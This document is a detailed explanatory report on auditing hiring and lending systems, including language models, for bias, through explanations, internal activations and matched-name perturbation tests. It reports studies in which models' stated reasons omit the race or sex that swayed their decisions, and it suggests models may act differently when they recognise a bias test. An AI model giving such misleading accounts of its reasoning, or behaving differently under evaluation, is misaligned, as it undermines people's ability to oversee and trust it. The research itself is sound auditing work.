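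For one test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and three co-authors gave models ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups and added weak evidence about each person, such as what they were doing or saying. They found that a model could choose according to a social bias and then cite the weak evidence as its reason.

In *Walk the Talk?*, for example, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The model's explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never sex.

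The same team measured faithfulness by comparing how much each detail affected a model's answers with how often the explanations cited it. A correlation of 1 would mean the two matched perfectly. On 30 of Turpin's questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. With so few questions, the differences could be due to chance.

The explanations also left out influences that made a model more cautious. When asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was incompetent, the models almost always answered that they could not tell, and the two GPT models called the question ambiguous in their explanations. But when the researchers removed the references to income, the GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help, so the mention of income had evidently contributed to their caution.

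Hiring studies have also found that models' explanations leave out race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined the explanations of three commercial models in conditions where their decisions favoured one group. Neither keyword searches nor a review by another model found an explanation that mentioned race or sex. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which had specific training in reasoning. For 63 résumés, changing the signs of the applicant's race or sex reversed its decision, but its reasoning did not acknowledge race or sex in any of these cases.

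Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, asked seven models, most of them small, to choose between invented doctors and give a short reason. Of the 21,143 reasons, at most 0.03% mentioned gender and at most 0.03% mentioned ethnicity, although names that signalled gender or ethnicity had a small effect on the choices. Patient ratings, which had by far the largest effect, appeared in 57–91% of reasons, depending on the model. Reasons of one or two sentences can be expected to omit some minor influences, but these omitted gender and ethnicity almost every time.

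Karvonen and Marks, like Gillani and Baig, chose in advance which attributes to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads a few applications and suggests attributes that might affect decisions. Another program then writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the attribute and one that weakens or removes it, and the model under audit decides on both. The method reports a hidden influence if the attribute shifts decisions by more than chance would explain and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

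Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They found hidden influences from sex and race, and from factors that nobody had told the auditing software to look for, including the formality of a loan applicant's writing and, in one model, a job applicant's ability to speak Spanish. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion. It called the debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in the first version, but said other strengths outweighed the same ratio in the second.

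To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain attributes. The method detected 85% of the biases they had told the model to conceal, and correctly left out all those they had told it to state openly.

Grok 4.1 Fast behaved differently from the other six models, raising one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But the method counts any discussion of an attribute as a mention, even if the response calls it irrelevant. It would therefore miss bias in a model that writes "race is not a factor" but is influenced by race. All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may state their reasons more or less fully.

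*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. An explanation can be incomplete without being false, but incompleteness is still a problem for a bias audit because the missing part may be the applicant's race. Auditors can use stated reasons to decide what to test next, such as the effect of career gaps if a model often cites them when it rejects people. The absence of race or sex from the stated reasons is not evidence that they had no influence.

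### Features inside a language model

If a language model's explanations of its decisions are unreliable, an auditor with white-box access can examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a résumé. To find the pattern that corresponds to sex, for example, researchers average the activations for texts about women and for texts about men, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is called a direction. Researchers can strengthen or remove that direction while the model runs to see whether its decisions change.

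Karvonen and Marks used this method to remove bias. They used artificial texts to find directions for race and sex in four open models, then moved each résumé's activations to the midpoint between the two groups. Differences in interview rates of up to 11 percentage points typically fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. This is good evidence that the directions carried the influence of race and sex that the models' explanations had left out. The edit also worked when the only sign of race was the applicant's college. In some models, it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

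A sparse autoencoder, a second model that breaks the activations down into thousands of features, gives a more detailed view. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) applied the technique to hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned the patient's race. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to the words "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

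They then strengthened this feature and asked the model whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in a small model and 80 in a larger one. The size of the increase means little, because they had tuned the strength to get many "yes" answers without garbling the text. Strengthening the equivalent feature for white patients had little effect, which is more informative. None of the models' explanations mentioned race.

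A feature's public label may not match what the feature responds to in the text being audited. One feature labeled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart-valve replacements in hospital notes. Attempts to reduce bias by switching off features have also had mixed results. When researchers asked a model to invent patients who abused cocaine, 88% of the patients were Black, and switching off a feature reduced that to 46%. In more realistic clinical tasks, the same approach did not reliably reduce bias.

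In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction in model activations that represents expertise by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by beginners. Strengthening this direction in one small model raised the share of job applicants it would hire from 50% to 75%, and reversing it cut the share to 25%. Activations along the direction varied with a person's demographic group, even though hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups.

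However, the evidence is uneven. In one of the three models, rejected applicants often had higher expertise readings than accepted ones, so the direction may not have measured what the researchers intended. The paper's text describes differences by race and sex in the career-advice test, but the caption of its main chart reports no significant differences.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) studied mortgage decisions using 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The main model tested approved both groups at similar rates, but the difference between the groups' activations grew through most of its layers. Adding that difference back at certain layers reversed nearly all the decisions. Pushing White applicants' activations towards those of Black applicants changed many decisions, while the opposite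 push changed few. In another model, the opposite push had the stronger effect.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing a model's outputs is not enough. But they multiplied the internal difference by between 5 and 40, so their experiment shows that the model could use the information, not that it does so in ordinary decisions. Their conclusion is still reasonable, because Karvonen and Marks found that models which treated groups equally in simple tests stopped doing so when the prompt described a real company. An internal difference gives an auditor a reason to test the model in more situations, but it is weak evidence that the system has disadvantaged anyone.

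These methods are also still hard to use in practice. Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders but could not trace the difference to particular features. Most published work uses small open models, and an employer that reaches a commercial model only over the internet can't examine its activations.

### Which of the five faults explanations reveal

An explanation audit is well suited to finding the résumé screener's career-gap penalty. SHAP will usually identify the gap as a factor, unless the model spreads the penalty over several overlapping inputs. Averaging the SHAP values separately for men and women will show whom the penalty hurts. If the screener is a language model, the auditor should not rely on its stated reasons and should confirm the penalty by changing the gap and rerunning the model.

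The postcode rule rejects applicants before their applications reach the model, so an explanation of the model alone does not reveal it. An auditor who can run the whole product can easily find the rule with a counterfactual explanation, which shows that a rejected applicant would have been scored if they had lived at a different address.

Attribution scores also miss the night-shift cut-off. They explain how an applicant got a score of 70, but that score is the same for every job, so they don't explain why it is too low for the night shift. A counterfactual explanation that includes the cut-off would show that the applicant would have passed at the usual mark of 60, but not which group the cut-off mostly excludes.

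If a model is trained to predict managers' ratings and those ratings are unfair, explanations won't reveal the unfairness, because even a perfect explanation shows only how the model predicts the ratings. Average attributions may show which inputs lower Black applicants' scores, but not whether those inputs should carry so much weight.

For applicants over 55, an explanation can show why the model ranked one person above another, but not whether the ranking was right.

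## How perturbation tests work and what a difference means

An auditor who suspects that a detail such as the applicant's name affects a decision can run a perturbation test, changing that detail and comparing the results. Black-box access is enough, and the auditor needs no records of real people's race or sex. Social scientists tested landlords and employers in much the same way for decades before anyone applied the method to software.

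### Experiments with matched applicants

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the method to the 1940s and 1950s, when US civic groups and researchers worked together to document discrimination that the law did not yet prohibit. In the 1970s the US housing department paid for large studies in which testers asked about homes in person.

The two testers in an in-person test never match exactly, and they know the purpose of the study, which may affect how they behave. These tests are also expensive, so most studies used only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could distort the result. Researchers who send written applications avoid most of these problems.

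*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other had a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. The researchers took the first names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many people in a street survey did not associate with a race.

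Names were assigned to the résumés at random, so the two sets of résumés were equally strong on average. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A White name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White applicants, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black applicants, an increase that could be due to chance.

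In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran an experiment to find out which companies discriminate. Bommasani and colleagues compared this experiment with the pymetrics data. Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies, aiming for 125 entry-level jobs at each company, all in different counties. For most jobs, they sent four pairs of applications over several days. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively White name. They also varied sex, age and other characteristics at random.

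The companies contacted 25.1% of the White applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants within 30 days, but the gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, after correcting for multiple tests so that no more than about 5% of the companies flagged should be false alarms. Men and women did equally well on average because the companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

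Both experiments measured a single stage of recruitment. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the callback. Similarly, a perturbation test of a résumé screener can't show what recruiters do with the scores.

### Testing software instead of employers

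Software is easier to test than an employer. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different résumés and compare averages. If a screener scores each application separately, an auditor can submit exactly the same résumé twice and see whether the name changed the result for that applicant. The test then has six steps:

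1. Choose a protected attribute and the details that will signal it.
2. Build realistic pairs that differ only in those details.
3. Check that the system picks up the signal.
4. Assign names to résumés at random, and submit the versions in random order.
5. Run each version several times.
6. Compare the results within each pair, and correct for the number of tests.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) show how much work the first three steps involve. They started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. They picked the name for each version at random from a list of 20 full names that strongly signalled that combination.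 They changed pronouns and titles to match, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities.

The researchers then asked the language models to state each applicant's race and sex. In most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Without this check, equal scores could mean that the model had not detected the applicant's race or sex.

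Eight versions of each of 801 applications make 6,408 documents, but the eight versions describe the same career, so they are not independent evidence. Gaebler and colleagues therefore treated the versions of each application as a cluster when they calculated margins of error. An auditor who skips this step can badly misjudge how certain a result is.

They also checked whether the result depended on how they set up the task. They translated the instructions into another language and back to get four new wordings, left out the interview transcripts, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The model they used for these checks still gave women and minority applicants moderately higher scores.

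Some attributes are harder to vary than names. To make an applicant 20 years older, an auditor has to change the graduation date, which either leaves a 20-year gap in the work history or requires adding 20 years of experience. The gap or the added experience could affect the score for reasons other than age.

The auditor should also use the deployer's settings. Vecchione and colleagues describe a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in which Amazon's face-recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a confidence threshold of 80% rather than the 99% the company recommended for public safety uses. The ACLU replied that 80% was the product's default. A test at 99% would have given little information about how the product worked for customers who kept the default.

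### Reading a result

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 résumés to a screener twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B.

| | Passes with group B name | Fails with group B name |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with group A name | 460 | 20 |
| Fails with group A name | 40 | 480 |

In 940 pairs the name made no difference to the decision. In 40 pairs the résumé passed only with the group B name, and in 20 it passed only with the group A name. If the screener favoured neither group, each of these 60 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures whether the split is too uneven for chance. With *b* changes in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is

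(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = (40 − 20)²/(40 + 20) = 400/60 = 6.7.

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant by the usual convention. Chance alone would produce a value of 6.7 or more in about 1 of 100 tests (p ≈ 0.01).

The selection rates are 48% for group A and 50% for group B, so the impact ratio is 0.96 and the screener satisfies the four-fifths rule. The z-test for past decisions would also miss the difference, because it treats the two sets of résumés as different people and gives a z of only 0.9. The paired test is more sensitive because it compares each résumé with its own altered copy, which removes the differences between strong and weak applicants.

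Auditors use the four-fifths rule to judge whether a gap in results is large, and McNemar's paired test to check whether the name affects decisions at all. Even a gap of two percentage points would cause about 10,000 applicants from group A to lose their place if a provider screened 500,000 of them.

In the Boston and Chicago experiment, employers favoured the White applicants in 111 advertisements and the Black applicants in 46, so the same calculation gives a statistic of 65²/157, or 26.9. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in a million times.

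A test that finds no significant difference may be too small. With 100 pairs instead of 1,000 and the same rates, the decision would change four times in one direction and twice in the other. The statistic would be 0.7, which is not significant, even though the screener is just as biased.

The result also depends on which résumés the auditor uses. In 83% of the advertisements that Bertrand and Mullainathan answered, the employer called nobody back, so those responses could not show whether employers preferred one group. Likewise, a screener that rejects both versions of every weak résumé will appear to treat the groups equally when tested on those résumés. An auditor can use more résumés near the pass mark, but the test will then overstate how often the name would change the decision for ordinary applicants. Comparing scores instead of decisions avoids the problem, because a name can lower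 a score without changing the decision.

An auditor who tests several attributes in many jobs also has to correct for false alarms, and can do so with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, as in an audit of past decisions.

### Measuring random variation first

The calculation above is easiest to interpret if the screener always gives the same résumé the same score, but many systems built on language models do not. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) describes tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. According to the campaign group's *Technical Annex* (2026), its researchers created ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then applied to each with the same résumé.

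On Talenteria, the legal officer's résumé got scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's got scores from 1.9 to 3.3. Scores also varied when the researchers sent the same résumé ten times to a single advertisement. Manatal was more consistent in one set of applications, where it gave eight of ten identical résumés 28%, but it gave another résumé both 55% and 78%. In Talenteria's automated video interviews, the legal officer's identical scripted answers got scores from 4.9 to 6.0.

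The variation was large enough to change decisions. The researchers told Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6, and two of the ten legal officer applications scored lower. The platform left both uncategorised instead of rejecting them, apparently because of a technical fault. If a résumé falls below the pass mark in 20% of runs, two runs will give different decisions about 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), even if the name stays the same.

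Talenteria (2026) acknowledged that such scores may vary and said that human reviewers can also weigh the same résumé differently. The company had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 models to the GPT-5 family, so the consistency of its scores may have changed. Manatal did not respond. Privacy International used the résumés of only two people and did not vary race or sex, so its results are evidence of inconsistency, not of bias against any group.

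This inconsistency makes a single pair of scores almost worthless as evidence. Someone who ran the legal officer's résumé once under each of two names might get 7.2 and 5.5, and wrongly conclude that the second name lowered the score by 1.7 points.

In a large test, random changes usually fall about equally in both directions, so they are more likely to hide bias than to create the appearance of it. If randomness adds 100 changed decisions in each direction to the earlier example, the split becomes 140 to 120. McNemar's statistic then falls from 6.7 to 1.5, which is not significant, even though the names still have the same effect.

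An auditor should therefore begin by submitting each résumé twice with nothing changed. If the two copies get different decisions for 200 of 1,000 résumés, randomness alone would produce a similar number of changes in the name test. Running each version several times and averaging the scores makes the name's effect easier to see. Averaging ten runs reduces the random variation to about a third of that in a single run. The auditor should still report how much individual scores vary, because a real applicant is usually scored only once.

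Auditors should also submit both versions at about the same time. Talenteria releases a new version of its product roughly once a month, so an auditor who tested group A's names in March and group B's in April could mistake the effect of an update for bias.

### What a name swap changes

A name can signal several things at once. Latoya may suggest a poor family as well as a Black one, Dorothy may suggest an older woman, and Mohammed may suggest a religion or a country of origin. If a screener gives Latoya a lower score because it associates the name with poverty, the auditor would be wrong to attribute the difference to race alone.

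Researchers can partly check whether employers are reacting to the social class a name suggests rather than to race. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared each name's callbacks with the share of babies given that name whose mothers had finished high school. The share was 70% for Black girls named Kenya and 31% for those named Latonya, yet Latonya got slightly more callbacks. If employers were reacting to class, names more common among children of better-educated mothers should have got more callbacks. Within each of the four groups by race and sex, the relationship was weakly negative and not statistically significant. But the check was weak because each female name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each male name on about 70.

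Kline and colleagues, who had far more applications, found no detectable difference between first names within the same race and sex. This is better evidence that employers were responding mainly to race. A language model may have learned other associations with names, so a software auditor should use many names for each group and also compare names within each group. If replacing Emily with Anne changes scores as much as replacing Emily with Lakisha, the test has not isolated the effect of race.

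Some critics say that no choice of names could solve the problem. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the model behind these tests, which treats race like a drug given to one of two otherwise identical patients. Kohler-Hausmann argues that social meanings and practices make up racial categories, so researchers cannot change race while keeping everything else the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, applies the objection to machine learning, where the same model reduces race to something like skin colour.

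Kohler-Hausmann also argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and judges it. Showing discrimination therefore requires more than showing that race made a difference. It also requires an account of what the racial category means in society and a moral theory of what would be fair.

The colleges in the Texas study show why it is difficult to change only an applicant's race. If a real applicant attended a historically Black college and the auditor leaves it on the résumé under a White name, the pair includes an unusual applicant. Replacing the college makes the pair easier to compare, but removes a detail through which a screener might disadvantage Black applicants.

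The objection applies to the law as well as to auditing. Phenomenal World (2019) quotes *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.*, in which a US court said that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else had been the same. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) finds the same causal idea of discrimination in field experiments, US law and several mathematical definitions of algorithmic fairness.

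An auditor cannot change an applicant's race but can easily change the name on an application. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the predominant view among researchers who study cause and effect is that such a test changes the decision-maker's perception of race, not race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question whether the effect of perceived race is the same thing as disparate treatment.

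*A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (Rose, 2023) offers a more developed reply. Rose, a co-author of the experiment on 108 companies, treats race as a social category and defines discrimination as acting on a person's perceived social identity. Under this definition, researchers need to measure which identity a signal conveys, not just rely on the race recorded in their data. Asking a language model to state each applicant's race is a simple way to do that.

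The reply is convincing for the limited claim that most auditors need to make. If changing the name Emily to Lakisha consistently lowers a score, the employer has no job-related reason for the drop, whether the model associates the name with race or with class. The critics have a stronger case when auditors treat the measured gap as the whole effect of race on an applicant's chances, or treat the absence of a gap as proof that a system is fair.

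According to Kline and colleagues, an employer influenced by an applicant's perceived race has nominally violated the Civil Rights Act, but it is unclear whether statistics from invented applicants would be enough to win a case. Such statistics may be more useful for deciding which companies to investigate.

### What perturbation tests miss

A name test can't detect bias that works through proxies the auditor leaves unchanged. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a system that deletes names, pronouns and other clear signs of identity before it scores an application. A name test would correctly show that names have no effect on the score, but it wouldn't measure the effect of the proxies that remain.

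When the researchers removed signs of race and sex from the Texas applications, the impact ratios changed little. A simple model could still predict both quite accurately from the remaining text. The researchers therefore consider a name test a conservative measure of disparate impact.

Unequal accuracy is also hard to detect with a name test, which compares the scores of two versions of an application but doesn't measure whether either score is right. An auditor can learn more by changing a qualification as well as the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this and found that better credentials helped White applicants more than Black applicants. If a screener adds five points to younger applicants' scores for a relevant certificate but only one point to older applicants' scores, its scores are probably less accurate for the older group.

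If the outcome a model predicts is biased, a perturbation test can detect the effect only when the bias affects how the model uses the inputs the auditor changes. The US health-care algorithm, for example, did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's race would not have revealed its bias.

Auditors also tend to vary the attributes they already suspect. Privacy International found that both platforms scored résumés written by ChatGPT higher than those written by the applicants, even though one ChatGPT résumé had placeholder text where the degree should be. An auditor who varied only names would have missed this difference. Talenteria says it does not intentionally favour such résumés, but that a résumé tailored to the job description may match more of the description's terms. Testing combinations of attributes quickly increases the number of tests, since ten attributes form 45 pairs.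 Arcuschin and colleagues' software suggests attributes to test, which reduces the guesswork, but its list may be incomplete.

Some systems don't use a name that an auditor could swap, including the game-based pymetrics models that had an adverse impact on Black applicants in some positions. An auditor could alter recorded game results, but would first have to know which patterns of play are more common in each group. Changing the apparent race or sex of the speaker in a video interview requires different actors or altered footage, so it is again hard to match two people exactly.

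### Which of the five faults perturbation tests reveal

An auditor can easily find the résumé screener's postcode rule with a perturbation test that changes the address and runs the whole product, because an otherwise identical applicant passes with one postcode and fails with another. A test that changes only names misses the rule. Addresses are worth testing because Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers called back more applicants from wealthier, better-educated or Whiter neighbourhoods.

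An auditor can also detect the career-gap penalty by adding or removing a gap. However, filling a two-year gap with a job also adds two years of experience. Moving the dates of earlier jobs keeps total experience the same but makes that experience older. Trying both helps separate the effect of the gap from the effects of the amount and age of experience. Neither test shows that the penalty hurts women more than men.

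The test may find that the screener undervalues Black applicants if the model has learned to associate Black names with low ratings. If the model relies on other details instead, such as past employers, changing the name has no effect. Even a clear difference in results between names would not show that managers' unfair ratings caused it.

A name test does not detect the night-shift cut-off, because a résumé gets the same score and needs the same 85 to pass whether or not the name is Hispanic. Submitting one résumé for several jobs would show that the night shift is harder to get, but not that the cut-off excludes nearly all Hispanic applicants.

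The inaccurate ranking of applicants over 55 is the hardest fault for this method to find. Changing the graduation date may raise some scores and lower others, leaving the average almost unchanged. The auditor might notice unusually large changes in both directions, but could not tell which scores were wrong.

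## What perturbation tests of language models have found

Since 2023, researchers have changed names, pronouns and other signals of identity in millions of prompts to language models. In most recent hiring tests, these changes have had a small effect, and any detectable effect has usually favoured women and Black applicants. But other tests have found the opposite, sometimes with the same model, so the design of each test matters as much as its result.

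### An early hiring test

Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 applications for teaching jobs in Texas and used them to test eight models available in April 2024: two from OpenAI, two from Mistral and four from Anthropic. Each model read the application and the job requirements, summarised the candidate's qualifications and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

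On average, the models scored female versions higher than male ones, and Black, Hispanic and Asian versions higher than White ones. The racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. The researchers call the gaps moderate and show them in charts without exact figures. When they told GPT-3.5 to follow EEOC guidance on discrimination, the gaps changed little.

This is the reverse of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers in Boston and Chicago. The journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the cause is post-training, the later stage of training in which developers adjust a model's answers, partly to correct bias. The researchers did not test this explanation.

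### Fourteen models, one question

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They matched invented candidates to 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" to offering each candidate a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was typically Black or White. Thirteen models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed in sex.

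The table gives results for five of the models, in percentage points. A positive number means the model output "yes" more often for White or male candidates.

| Model | White rate minus Black rate | Male rate minus female rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

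GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, was the only one that significantly favoured White or male candidates. Its racial gap was close to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large US employers. Changing the name changed its decision in only 5.8% of pairs, 953 times in favour of the White candidate and 443 times in favour of the Black one. In the other direction, Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black candidates, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, 5.80 points in favour of women. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap.

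### Model version

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. Their data show clear differences between models, but the claim about generations depends on a single model from 2023. That claim also fits poorly with the Texas test, in which a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants, as did other early models. The two teams used different applications, and the Texas team asked for a score while Gao's team asked for a yes or no. Either difference could have affected the direction of bias.

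Results can also vary with model size. Llama 3.3 70B, which is larger and slightly newer than Llama 3.1 8B, had no significant racial gap, so an auditor can't assume that two models from the same developer behave alike.

### Scores, rankings and salaries

A model can favour one group when it scores applicants one at a time and another when it ranks several side by side. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested this in several formats, with fourteen models judging 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education.

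When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 places lower than White claimants on average, and Black claimants did not differ detectably from White claimants. These effects are tiny. Ranking 0.067 places lower on average means losing about one place in every fifteen rankings.

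Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among the claimants. When the appeals were identical except for the names, most models almost always gave everyone the same amount. The average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121 when the appeals described different situations. Lukk suggests that the models may recognise an obvious bias test and behave more carefully. Chance may also explain part of the increase, because the average ignores which group gained, so random differences in either direction raise it.

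Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending and hospital triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models current in September 2026: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants, about half of Lukk's figure, and the gap in shortlisting rates was 0.2 percentage points.

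To find out how small an effect their method could detect, the researchers added artificial gaps to some rankings and checked whether the method recovered them. It measured a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. With extra data, they ruled out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants, but could not do so for lending or triage. The triage results have another weakness. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of the profiles, reports a clinician's objection that a yes-or-no decision doesn't fit triage, because triage assigns patients a priority and does not reject them.

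The same experiment makes it less clear that models hide their preferences when they recognise a test. The models tied every set of applications that differed only in race, as well as every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what the requests were for, they described both kinds as bias tests 89% of the time. They may have given ties because that is the correct answer for otherwise identical applications. Either way, an auditor who asks a model to rank such applications, and allows ties, will learn almost nothing.

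Salary estimates have often favoured men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and sent about 1.49 million requests to five older or smaller models. They tested each model in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, salary estimates were higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

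Much of that gap is not due to names. The male and female versions also contained different descriptions, such as "technical" for a man and "understanding" for a woman. Keita and colleagues tested names and descriptions separately in a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but male names, titles and pronouns raised it in only four. The models' lists of suitable jobs differed much less by sex, though they suggested management slightly more often for men.

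Lukk describes an earlier study by Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when choosing between candidates but assigned women lower salaries. This may be because the models learned about existing pay gaps from their training text, while post-training mainly affected how they choose between people.

Disparities found in lending can also run in the opposite direction from those usually found in hiring. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment by Bowen and three co-authors, who changed the applicant's race in real loan applications. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical applicants.

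### The order of candidates

When a model compares several applicants, the order in which they are listed can matter as much as their names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average. Relative to the spread of the rankings, this was about twice the largest effect of race or sex, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

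If an auditor always listed the White applicant first, the advantage of being listed first would look like racial bias. To avoid this, the auditor has to put each group in each position equally often. Order can also affect real applicants. If an employer's model compares them in alphabetical order, it may favour people whose names begin with A.

### Wording and realistic context

Small changes in wording sometimes have little effect, as in the Texas test. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, rewording changed the racial gap by 0.01 points. Their first comparison had seemed to show that rewording reversed the gap, with a change of 0.32 points, but the Black and White names in that part of the experiment were attached to different applications.

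Adding information about the employer can have a much larger effect. Karvonen and Marks tested this on eight models, four commercial and four open. Marks works at Anthropic, which made two of the models. They took real IT résumés, changed the names and pronouns, and asked the models whether each candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, one of which also explicitly prohibited discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups.

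In the simple version of the test, the open models' racial gaps were at most about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from its careers website. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

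All these gaps favoured Black candidates. Similar but generally smaller gaps favoured women. Meta's text mentioned people from all backgrounds, so the researchers suspected that this language caused the gaps. They deleted the passages about diversity, but the gaps remained about as large. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Other changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When the prompt included Meta's description, asking the three commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the measurable racial gap. An instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10% brought it back. Across the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points, and 15 for some combinations of model, context and instruction.

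One reason may be that the simple test contained few close decisions, which a small preference is most likely to change. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% in the realistic setting, while Gemma 2 27B accepted 95% and 80%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 27B also developed a gap even though its acceptance rate fell only from 93% to 83%.

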